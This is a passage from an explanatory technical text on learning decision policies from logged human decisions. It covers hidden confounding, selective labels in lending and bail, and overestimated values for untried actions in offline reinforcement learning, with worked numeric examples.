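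Their first case is Head Start, a preschool programme for children from low-income families. The survey data cover 3,826 children, of whom 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 went to other preschools and 1,051 went to none. Parents and programme staff decided who attended, partly for reasons missing from the survey. The outcome was a vocabulary test score. A method that assumed no hidden confounding produced a policy of sending no children to Head Start. The robust method produced a policy that gave priority to children with low family income and less educated mothers.

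The confounding here arose from people's own choices, which makes it more realistic than most tests of these methods. But nobody tried either policy, so the study shows only that the assumption about hidden factors changes the recommendation. Jin and colleagues note that the robust policy fits the programme's mission, but that doesn't show it would raise test scores.

The second case is a job-training study of 9,223 applicants. The organisers decided at random who was eligible, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment. Most of these were eligible people who did not take the training. Those who did take it may have been more motivated or have had fewer problems with childcare or transport.

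The policy that ignored hidden factors trained nearly everyone. With Γ at 2, a policy chosen for its worst-case earnings trained only people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. A policy chosen for its worst-case improvement over no training already trained almost nobody with Γ at 1.5.

Jin and colleagues then used the random eligibility to find plausible values of Γ, and got 4.5 for the first kind of policy and 2.5 for the second. At those values, both kinds of policy assign hardly anyone to training. The researchers sensibly recommend looking at results for a range of values, but those results can vary from training nearly everyone to training almost no one.

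### Hidden influences on a series of decisions

Small amounts of confounding can add up when people make many decisions in a row. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether the outcome is good, and the actions have no effect. At each step, people are slightly more likely to take action 1 if the toss was good. Their Γ compares the odds of an action in two cases with the same record but different hidden factors, so its values are not interchangeable with those in the clinic table.

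If Γ is 2 in this example, people take action 1 about 59% of the time after a good toss and 41% after a bad one. Among single-step episodes with action 1, 59% end well. Among episodes with action 1 ten times in a row, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by 2⁵ = 32 to 1, so about 97% end well. An agent would conclude that always taking action 1 is almost sure to succeed, when the true chance is 50%. The odds grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the agent would make the same mistake with an infinite log.

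Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden factor influences only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. They argue that this is reasonable when an expert makes the first decision using unrecorded information and staff then follow a standard protocol. For example, an emergency doctor may decide whether to give antibiotics partly based on conditions missing from the patient's record, while later treatment may depend mainly on recorded vital signs.

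The researchers tested this in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with up to five decisions per patient. Giving antibiotics at the start was better in the simulator. The researchers added a hidden factor with a Γ of 5, and their bounds still showed that antibiotics were better for assumed values of Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound showed this only up to 1.75.

They also simulated two ways of helping autistic children to speak. In one version, with a Γ of 2, ordinary evaluation chose the wrong policy, while the new bounds showed that hidden factors could account for that policy's apparent advantage. In both tests, the researchers built the simulation so that only one decision was confounded. If later decisions also depend on unrecorded information, the bounds may be too narrow.

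### Proxies and instruments

Bounds are unnecessary if the log contains other data that reveal the effect of the hidden factor. One blood test was not enough to correct the clinic's log, but two can be. Suppose tests A and B are each positive in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and depend on nothing except severity. To avoid fractions of patients, take a log ten times as large, with 5,000 patients on the strong treatment:

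| Test A | Patients | Test B positive | Test B negative | Deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 3,700 | 2,900 | 800 | 722 |
| Negative | 1,300 | 800 | 500 | 188 |

The analyst looks for two numbers, one for a positive test B and one for a negative, that give the right number of deaths in both rows:

2,900*h*₁ + 800*h*₀ = 722

800*h*₁ + 500*h*₀ = 188

The solution is *h*₁ = 0.26 and *h*₀ = −0.04. These values correct for the errors in test B; they are not death rates, since one is negative. Half of all patients test positive on B, so the death rate if everyone got the strong treatment is 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × (−0.04) = 11%. The same calculation for the weak treatment gives 22%, and both rates are correct even though nobody recorded severity.

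This method is called proximal learning, and the numbers *h* form a bridge function. It assumes that test A is related to the outcome only through severity and the treatment, so it can still work if doctors used test A to choose treatments. It also assumes that the treatment does not influence test B, and it generally fails if the treatment does. The tests must also carry enough information about severity, or the equations have no unique solution.

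An instrument, which is something that shifts the treatment decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, can also help. Suppose deliveries of the strong treatment arrive late on random days, and on those days doctors give it to 50% of severe cases instead of 90%. The share of all patients treated with it falls from 50% to 30%, and the death rate rises from 12.9% to 16.9%. Dividing the 4-point rise in deaths by the 20-point fall in treatment shows that the treatment lowers the risk of death by an average of 20 percentage points among patients whose treatment changed because of the delay.

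That is correct for severe cases, whose treatment depended on the delivery, but the average effect for all patients is 11 points. Jin and colleagues point out that developers cannot identify in advance which new patients an instrument would have affected, so it is hard to base a policy on such an estimate. The estimate would also be wrong if late deliveries delayed other medicines. For longer tasks, Shao describes work that uses an instrument at every step, but few archives are likely to contain an instrument for each one.

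### Tests with artificial confounding

Researchers have recently built these ideas into offline reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each action. Their version, Causal-DQN, estimates a worst case:

1. For the share of cases in which the demonstrator took the action, it uses the recorded reward and the estimated value of the next situation.
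2. For the remaining cases, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next situation.

In the clinic, with a reward of −1 for each death, the strong treatment gets 0.5 × (−0.182) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.591 and the weak one gets −0.538. These values correspond to the worst cases of 591 and 538 deaths, so this method would also choose the weak treatment.

Causal-DQN did much better in 12 Atari games. The demonstrator, a trained program, saw the whole screen, but the researchers hid parts of it from the learner. In Pong, they hid the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look more effective in the data than they are. Causal-DQN learned to aim for the corners instead, and it won about as convincingly as the demonstrator.

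On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 across the games. An ordinary DQN trained on the same demonstrator's play averaged 0.10, and one that learned from its own play with the masked screen averaged 0.13. But training stopped after a million steps, and the DQN that learned from its own play usually began to improve only after about 3 million. Causal-DQN also kept collecting new data from the demonstrator during training, which is impossible with a fixed archive. Its formula penalises actions that the demonstrator seldom took, so some of the improvement may come from staying close to what a very good player did.

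Hess and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, measuring how much each policy improved on random choice. When the hidden factor was weak (Γ = 2), an ordinary method gained 1.30 and theirs gained 1.12. When it was stronger (Γ = 6), the ordinary method gained 0.18 and theirs gained 0.89. They gave their method the true value of Γ in these tests, but in another test it still beat the ordinary method when Γ was set far too high.

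They also used data from real patients in the International Stroke Trial, which had assigned treatments at random. To create confounding, they removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method produced the best policy, except when they set Γ very low. The outcomes were real, but the researchers had chosen the hidden factor and how it related to treatment.

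Proxy methods have had similar tests. A method by da Costa Cunha and colleagues earned about 65% more reward under confounding in invented tasks of setting doses, setting prices and targeting customers. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies to correct the estimated reward when part of the context is hidden. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines proxies and instruments from several datasets when no single dataset is sufficient. Its guarantees require assumptions about which causes stay the same across datasets, and its evidence so far comes from numerical experiments.

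Researchers test these methods on artificial confounding because scoring a policy requires knowing what would have happened under it, and a real confounded log does not contain that information. These tests show that the methods can work when their assumptions hold, but give little indication of how often those assumptions hold in a hospital or a bank.

### Combining a log with new trials

Some methods use the log only as a starting point. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an agent that begins with a confounded log and then tries policies itself. Its algorithm combines the two sources and favours options whose value could still turn out to be high. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) uses a confounded log to design extra rewards that guide an agent while it practises. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the approach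 to continuous actions. It also notes that conservative Q-learning, a common way of handling actions that are rare in a log, does not correct for hidden confounders.

Even a small trial would be more useful to the clinic than a much larger log. If treatment were assigned at random, about 175 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between death rates of 11% and 22%, and nobody would need to record severity. But the doctors already believe that severely ill patients need the strong treatment, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical.

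## Outcomes recorded only for the cases people let through

The clinic's log recorded whether each patient lived or died, whichever treatment they received. Bail and loan records have no outcomes for people whom a judge detained or a bank refused, a problem called selective labels. Hiring records have the same gap, because a firm never reviews the performance of a candidate it turned down.

In an invented example, 1,000 people with identical files apply for a loan. An interviewer talks to each of them and approves 300.

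| Interviewer's decision | Applicants | Would default | Default rate | Outcome in the log |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Approve | 300 | 15 | 5% | Yes |
| Refuse | 700 | 175 | 25% | No |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 190 | 19% | |

The interviewer judges people well, but the log doesn't record how. A model trained on the 300 loans learns that people with this file default 5% of the time, so it predicts 5% for all 1,000. Testing on held-out loans gives the same figure, because the interviewer approved those too. If the bank drops the interview and lends to everyone, 19% default.

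Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $10,000 on each default, so that lending is profitable if the chance of default is below about 9%. With the interviewer, the bank makes $135,000. The model's prediction implies that the bank would make $450,000 by lending to everyone, but it would actually lose $1,090,000.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as a model estimating the wrong probability. The bank wants P(default | file), but its log can only be used to estimate P(default | file, approved).

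This bank would at least discover its mistake, because the bad loans would go unpaid. The opposite mistake, refusing a group of good borrowers, can last indefinitely. Those borrowers never get loans, so there are no repayments to show that the model was wrong, and retraining it on the loans it approved adds no information about them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which every model in a certain range accepts only one kind of applicant. Those applicants all turn out well, and the new data contain no information about anyone else.

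### Giving some approved cases more weight

A standard correction, inverse probability weighting, weights each approved applicant by 1 divided by the chance of approval for people with the same file. Suppose a second bank approves 800 of 1,000 applicants with steady jobs and 200 of 1,000 with irregular work. Of those approved, 4% of the steady workers and 20% of the irregular workers default, so the default rate among the bank's 1,000 loans is 7.2%. The correction counts each approved steady worker as 1.25 people and each approved irregular worker as 5, which gives 240 defaults among 2,000 applicants, or 12%.

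That answer is right if approval within each group was unrelated to who would repay. The correction leaves the first bank's estimate at 5%, because its 300 borrowers have identical files and therefore equal weights.

Weighting also fails if lenders never approve people with a certain file, since no borrower has a file like theirs. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is common under selective labels, because the cases experts find easiest are often the ones they always refuse. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

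### Learning from lenient judges

Some judges release more defendants than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, a lenient judge's log shows what happened to people whom a strict judge would have detained. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used this in a method called contraction, which tests a risk model against human judges:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
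2. Take the defendants whom that judge released, all of whom have recorded outcomes, and rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Choose a stricter judge to compare with the model.
4. Starting with the riskiest, move people from "released" to "detained" until the release rate equals the stricter judge's.
5. Count the missed court dates among those still released, and divide by all the cases the lenient judge heard.
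6. Compare the result with the stricter judge's rate.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient one releases 900 people, of whom 180 miss court. The strict one releases 750, of whom 135 miss court. The model picks out the 150 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, and 60 of those missed court. Detaining those 150 as well would have left 750 people released and 120 missed dates, 15 fewer than under the strict judge, and this comparison uses only recorded outcomes.

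Contraction cannot test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did, and its estimates are noisy if that judge heard few cases. It also counts everyone that judge detained as detained, so the estimate may be well off if the model would have released many of them. If the court gives its lenient judges easier cases, the comparison is unfair.

The same two judges' logs also help estimate how many defendants would miss court if the city released everyone. The lenient judge's log has 180 missed dates and 100 people with no outcome, so the total for 1,000 cases is between 180 and 280. The strict judge's log gives a wider range, 135 to 385. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach, treating the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable.

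An analyst can extrapolate to the last 100 people. Going from 750 releases to 900 added 45 missed court dates, or 3 for every 10 additional people released. If the last 100 missed dates at the same rate, the total would be 210. But even a lenient judge kept them in jail, so the true number may be higher.

### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict missed court dates from the current charge, criminal record and age.

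Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The missed-court rate comes entirely from recorded outcomes. However, it does not show whether the judges had detained the riskier half of the group.

The researchers compared strict and lenient judges and found that the stricter ones chose the additional people they detained from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest people whom lenient judges released. They estimated that the model could have prevented as many missed court dates as the stricter judges did while detaining roughly half as many additional people.

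The best-known estimates come from a simulation in which the model ranked all defendants and decided whom to detain. Missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have detained up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. The researchers had no outcomes for people whom judges detained but the model would release, so they estimated them from released defendants with similar records. If judges, like the interviewer at the bank, had good reasons that the files omit, the true gains are smaller. The 41.9% estimate is especially vulnerable to this problem, because contraction can test the effect of detaining more people but not of releasing more.

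Another objection is that judges may have been pursuing other aims. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the city's judges as deciding based on whether a defendant would fail to appear. But a judge may also worry about violence, or hesitate to jail someone who supports a family. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis for other outcomes and found that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in detention. Their data could not capture everything a judge might value, though, no court tried the policy, and judges might have ignored the model's advice.

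Later work makes it harder to explain the results by judges' preferences alone. Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. His test allows for judges who have private information and weigh the two kinds of error differently. The estimate is a minimum, so it doesn't show how well the other judges predict. The finding is much narrower than a gain of 24.7%, and better supported for that reason.

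### Learning from cases where experts agree

When experts always refuse a certain kind of case, no difference in leniency can reveal its outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova's remedy is to trust the experts in exactly those cases:

1. Train one model to predict the experts' decisions, which the log records for everyone.
2. Find cases in which the predicted chance of the decision that reveals an outcome is below a small cutoff, such as 5%.
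3. Add those cases to the training data with the outcome that the experts' decision implies.
4. Train a second model on these and the recorded outcomes, using weights to correct for the remaining selection.

They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate. The log shows whether authorities removed a child from home within two years, but only for those they investigated. The added cases made almost no difference to overall accuracy, probably because workers rarely dismissed a referral with near certainty.

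In a second test, the researchers relabelled every case with a 90% or lower chance of investigation as dismissed and safe. A model trained only on investigated cases now did poorly on the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated cases did not reveal this. The added labels fixed the problem. But the relabelling guaranteed that the workers were right to dismiss these cases, so the test shows what the method can do with reliable experts, not whether real experts are reliable.

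If the experts agree but are wrong, the method can do harm. Suppose every loan officer refuses street traders, though only 4% of them would default. The bank's log has no outcomes for street traders, so the method adds them all as defaulters. This gives the model false evidence about a group for which it previously had none. A test set with the same added labels would count the model's wrong predictions as correct.

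De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, accept that workers may agree because they share errors or biases, and that the log alone cannot rule this out. They suggest comparing how the method affects different demographic groups, but only as a warning sign. Usually only one worker handles each call, so their method estimates how much each worker's past decisions influence a prediction, and infers agreement only if the prediction doesn't rest on one or a few workers.

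Expert judgement is also useful where outcomes are recorded. Removal from home is only a proxy for danger to a child, since a family may need help short of removal. The 2021 study found cases that hotline workers consistently treated as high risk but that a model trained to predict removals missed. The model became considerably more precise on such cases when it learned from judgements on which the workers agreed.

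The method does not help with the 1,000 identical loan applicants. The chance of approval for their file is 30%, well above any sensible cutoff, so the method adds no labels and the model still predicts 5%.

After doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy tests for patients whose outcome is certain and asks experts to guess the outcome for each of the others. This brings the missing patients into the evaluation, but if doctors in general are too pessimistic about some patients, the guesses will probably share the error that led to the withdrawal.

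### Approving some cases in order to learn

The bank could lend to some of the people its interviewer turns down. If it picks 1 in 20 of the 700 at random, it makes 35 extra loans, and about 9 of them default. Each of the 35 represents 20 refused applicants, so the bank can estimate that about 175 of the 700 would have defaulted. Adding the 15 defaults among approved applicants gives the correct default rate of 19%.

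The extra loans lose about $61,000 on average. The estimated default rate of 25% has a wide margin of error, about 14 points, but it is still precise enough to show that lending to this group loses money. Nobody needs to record the interviewer's reasons, because the refused applicants who get loans are chosen at random.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studied how to weigh the losses from such approvals against the information they provide. If a decision-maker ignores the differences between applicants, the best policy is to approve as long as the estimated chance of success is above a threshold. The threshold starts low, because early outcomes are useful for many later decisions, and rises as outcomes accumulate. A bank following this policy would at first accept some loans that look slightly unprofitable.

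Random approval needs the fewest assumptions of these remedies, but it isn't always acceptable. Default harms the borrower as well as the lender, and few courts would release dangerous defendants at random. Courts already assign cases to judges at random, which is less objectionable, but this reveals outcomes only for defendants whom the most lenient judge would release. Neither method reveals outcomes for people who never applied for a loan or whom the police never arrested.

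### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Without new trials or assumptions about the refused applicants, the first bank can conclude only that between 15 and 715 of its 1,000 applicants would default. That range is too wide for the bank to decide whether to lend, but ranges of this kind can sometimes show which of two rules is better.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) work out when this is possible for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a bank wants to replace its current prediction rule. When the old and new rules make the same prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so a missing outcome cannot favour either. When they differ, exactly one is right, so the worst case for the new rule is that the old rule was right every time the outcome is missing.

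Suppose the rules differ on 100 past applicants, of whom 70 have a recorded outcome. The new rule was right on 60 of these and the old rule on 10. Even if the old rule was right on all 30 applicants without outcomes, its total would be 40, so the new rule makes at least 20 fewer errors. The bank still can't calculate the overall accuracy of either rule. If only 40 of the 100 had outcomes, the comparison would be undecided even if the new rule was right on all 40, because the old rule could be right on the other 60.

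Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to two groups at once, such as men and women. They ask whether a rule could be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the old rule fails their test, they construct a single replacement that does better whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The result holds even if officials used information missing from the files. But the log must contain some outcomes of both types for every kind of case, which excludes defendants whom all judges detain. The October 2026 draft is theoretical, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

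Their exact results, as opposed to ranges, require outcomes to be missing at random. Among people with the same file, those with a recorded outcome must be no different from those without one, which is not true of the interviewer's applicants.

A bank may care more about its worst losses than about the average. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges for conditional value at risk, the average loss among a chosen share of the worst cases. If the first bank lent to everyone and counted each repaid loan as no loss, the average loss on its worst 200 loans would be between $750 and $10,000, depending on the missing outcomes. The true figure is $9,500. The method also ranks groups of cases by how much their outcomes would narrow the range for each dollar spent on collecting them. A bank could use this ranking to choose which refused applicants to approve as a test.

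### When someone decides what to measure

People's decisions also determine which measurements a log contains. In the pneumonia data used by Caruana and colleagues, most patients have a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage or heart failure. The zero means that staff didn't measure it or assumed it was normal. A model trained on this data learned that these patients had a lower risk of death, apparently because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

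As with asthma, the prediction is sound only while doctors keep behaving as they did. If the laboratory closes for a weekend, very ill patients will have a 0 too, and the model will rate them as safer. An agent that chose the tests itself could lower a patient's predicted risk by not ordering a test.

Heart rate is a more extreme case. It was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no recorded values fell between 40 and 120 beats per minute, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. Staff had apparently entered 0 for any rate in that range. If a hospital installed monitors that recorded every patient's pulse, most of its patients would have values absent from the model's training data. Caruana and colleagues noticed the gap only because the graph of risk against heart rate looked odd.

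Selective testing can also distort estimates of a test's accuracy, a problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines it in models that use heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. Doctors order a definitive test for everyone flagged and for a random tenth of the rest. Their log contains 82 confirmed cases, 80 of which the model had flagged, so the model appears to catch 98% of cases when it catches 80%.

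The way analysts treat the blanks can even change which group looks more dangerous. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) discusses police searches, where officers learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 people, half with a 30% chance of carrying contraband and half with a 10% chance. Police search only the first half of group A but everyone in group B:

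| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People searched | 100 | 200 |
| Contraband found | 30 | 40 |
| Rate among people searched | 30% | 20% |
| Rate if unsearched people count as carrying nothing | 15% | 20% |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |

A model trained only on searches rates group B as less risky, so police bias works in that group's favour. If analysts count unsearched people as innocent, the model rates group B as more risky instead.

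In criminal records, someone who commits a crime and is never caught looks the same as someone who commits none, so re-arrest rates depend partly on where the police patrol. Suppose 10% of released people in one neighbourhood reoffend and police catch half of them, while 12% reoffend in another and police catch a quarter. The re-arrest rates are 5% and 3%, so a model that uses addresses will rate people in the first neighbourhood as more likely to reoffend, when they are actually less likely to.

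*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses arrests to show that adding information can make a model worse. Leaving out a person's address would make the model less accurate at predicting arrest but better at predicting crime. The paper recommends dropping a feature if, given the other features in the model, it is related to the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions. Developers usually need evidence from outside the log to apply this rule, because the log doesn't record the true outcome.

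## Actions that people rarely or never tried

A bank's log has no repayment data for people it refused a loan. Many logs similarly contain few or no examples of certain actions. For example, drivers rarely pass a queue on the hard shoulder, and doctors rarely leave a critically ill patient untreated. A behavioural clone copies what people did, so it mostly avoids such actions, although its errors can compound and lead it to take them. An agent trained by offline reinforcement learning compares the values of the available actions, so it has to estimate values even for actions that nobody took.

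Researchers write this value as Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. In Q-learning, a common method, each row of the log moves Q(*s*, *a*) towards a target:

*r* + γ × max over *a*′ of Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ is the recorded next situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent estimates the value of *s*′ itself, and the maximum covers every possible action, including those missing from the log.

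### How the maximum picks out mistakes

Suppose an agent learns motorway driving from a log. Staying in lane earns a reward of 1 per step and leaves the car in the same kind of situation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in lane is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Action | Rows in the log | True value | Agent's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay in lane | 9,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Change lane | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
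| Use the hard shoulder | 0 | 0 | 14 |

A neural network estimates a value for any action, including those with no data. Here it may have learned that an empty road ahead is good, and the hard shoulder is empty. The target for staying in lane uses the highest estimate, which is now 14 for the hard shoulder, so it becomes 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 instead of 10. If joining the motorway earns no reward itself and leads to this situation, its target rises from 9 to 12.6. The values of both actions are now wrong too, even though each may have thousands of rows of data.

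The error can also reinforce itself. The same network estimates all the values, so raising its estimate for staying in lane may raise its estimate for the hard shoulder. If the estimate for the hard shoulder is always 4 points higher, the estimate for staying in lane climbs to 46. If it is always 20% higher, the target is 1 + 1.08 times the current estimate, which grows without limit. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) describes this cycle and shows value estimates exploding in practice.

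The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose three actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. The highest estimate is 14 unless all three are too low, so on average it is 7/8 × 14 + 1/8 × 6 = 13, which is 3 too high. Estimates for actions with less data are likely to have larger errors, and the highest estimate tends to be one with a large upward error.

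An agent that learned by trial and error would soon drive on the hard shoulder, get a poor result and lower its estimate of that action's value. An agent that learns from a fixed log never gets that result, and further training only repeats the same rows. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) call this problem extrapolation error, a wrong value estimate for an action that is rare or absent in the log. They point out that overestimates can help an agent that is free to experiment by leading it to try unfamiliar actions.

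### Agents that did worse than their own data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a method that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the action with the highest value. In three experiments, an agent learned from a log without acting:

- One agent practised for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions. A new agent then learned from the whole varied record.
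- Two agents learned at the same time from the same growing log, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- A fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behaviour, and a new agent learned from those.

Each time, the agent that could not act did much worse than the agent that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The experiment with shared data is the most revealing because both agents used the same algorithm and the same rows. Only one agent's choices produced those rows, so the results of its mistakes soon appeared in the log.

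With expert data, the learner quickly began to prefer actions that the expert never took, and failed to learn the task. A log of consistently good decisions contains no evidence that the alternatives are bad. Hidden confounders cannot explain these failures, since the recorded agents were programs with the same information as the learner.

### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues found a medical version of the problem in the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, their agent chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each had five dose levels, including none, which made 25 combinations. The agent received a positive reward at the end if the patient survived and a negative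 one if not.

The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high scores for organ failure. In the records, most such patients received aggressive treatment, and many died because they were so ill. The records included no similar patients who went untreated. Gottesman and colleagues explain that the algorithm therefore rated actions that were rarely or never tried as possibly better than treatments with known poor results.

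In an invented example, survival is worth +100 and death −100. If half of the sickest patients die despite aggressive treatment, treating them has an average value of 0. Untreated patients in the records are mostly much less ill, and 95% of them survive, so leaving patients untreated has an average value of +90. A network that partly applies that average to the sickest patients will recommend leaving them untreated.

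In the clinic example, adding a column for severity corrected the agent's choice because doctors had given each treatment to both severe and mild cases. The sepsis data already included a severity score, but a column can't supply outcomes for a combination of severity and treatment that never occurred. Any exceptions may also mislead, since a doctor who withholds treatment from a patient with a very bad score may have seen signs of recovery that the score misses.

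Gottesman and colleagues also trained an agent whose only decision was whether to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. Limiting an agent to one decision makes the calculation easier, but can lead the agent to choose that action when a different one is needed.

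### Choosing among actions that people took

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning or BCQ, keeps the agent close to recorded actions:

1. A generative model learns from the log which actions people tend to take in each situation.
2. In a new situation, the model proposes several such actions.
3. Another network adjusts each proposal slightly, within a fixed limit, to increase its estimated value.
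4. The agent takes the proposal with the highest estimated value.
5. During training, the target uses the best of these proposals instead of the best of all actions. Two networks estimate each value, and the lower estimate gets more weight.

In the motorway example, the model would not generate the hard shoulder as an option, so the target for staying in lane would go back to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The number of generated actions and the size of the adjustment control how closely BCQ keeps to the recorded actions. BCQ is the same as behavioural cloning when it uses one generated action and no adjustment, and the same as ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited.

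Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simple version of the method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any situation in the log. The proof assumes that each action always has the same result and that the log continues from every situation it reaches, unless the task ends there. One row is then enough to learn what an action does. If results vary by chance, as they do with patients, some error may remain even with a very large number of rows.

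BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all three kinds of experiment. It also did much better than a noisy expert that chose 30% of its actions at random. With clean expert data, however, plain cloning did best.

### Lowering the value of unsupported actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave all actions available but lower the values of those with little support in the log. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, minimises two terms together:

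α × (average Q of the learned policy's actions − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ × average (Q − target)²

The second term is ordinary Q-learning. The first lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of actions that people took, and α sets how strongly. If a table stores a separate value for each action, the minimum for a fixed target is

Q(*s*, *a*) = target − α × (μ(*a* | *s*) / π_β(*a* | *s*) − 1),

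where μ is the learned policy and π_β is the behaviour policy.

Suppose drivers did use the hard shoulder in 1% of the recorded motorway decisions, stayed in lane in 90% and changed lane in 9%. The agent still overestimates the value of the hard shoulder and would choose it half the time, staying in lane otherwise. With α = 0.5, the value of the hard shoulder drops from 14 to 14 − 0.5 × (0.5/0.01 − 1) = −10.5. The value of staying in lane rises slightly to 10.2 and that of changing lane to 8.5, so the agent now prefers to stay in lane.

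The hard shoulder's true value was 0, so the estimate of −10.5 is far too low, but the error no longer leads the agent to choose it. Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, then with high probability the estimated value of the whole policy will be no higher than its true value. Estimates for individual recorded actions can still be too high. Unlike BCQ, the method does not need a separate model of how people behaved, which can be hard to learn when a log mixes many people's habits.

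### Pessimism and the coverage it needs

Pessimism means ranking actions by a cautious estimate of their reward instead of a best guess. A simple version takes each action's average reward and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the action's number of rows, *n*, grows. With a penalty of 10/√*n*, an action with 400 rows and an average reward of 10 scores 9.5. An action with 4 rows and an average of 12 scores 7, so the agent chooses the first action.

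Pessimistic methods still need the log to cover a good policy's actions, but not every bad alternative, because they avoid those anyway. For single decisions, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that the log lacks a given policy's action in at most 4*SC*/(9*N*) of cases on average, where *S* is the number of distinct situations, *N* is the number of rows and *C* is a coefficient measuring how well the log covers that policy's actions. With 100 situations, 10,000 rows and a coefficient of 10, that share is at most about 4.4%.

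A pessimistic agent cannot discover a good action that people never took. If minimal treatment were best for some very sick patients, the agent would probably miss it, and only new trials could settle the question.

### When value learning beats imitation

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare limits on how far cloning and a pessimistic method fall short of the best policy. They assume that an episode's total reward is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are:

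Cloning: (C* − 1)*H*/2 + *SH*/*N*

Pessimistic learning: √(C**SH*/*N*) + C**SH*/*N*

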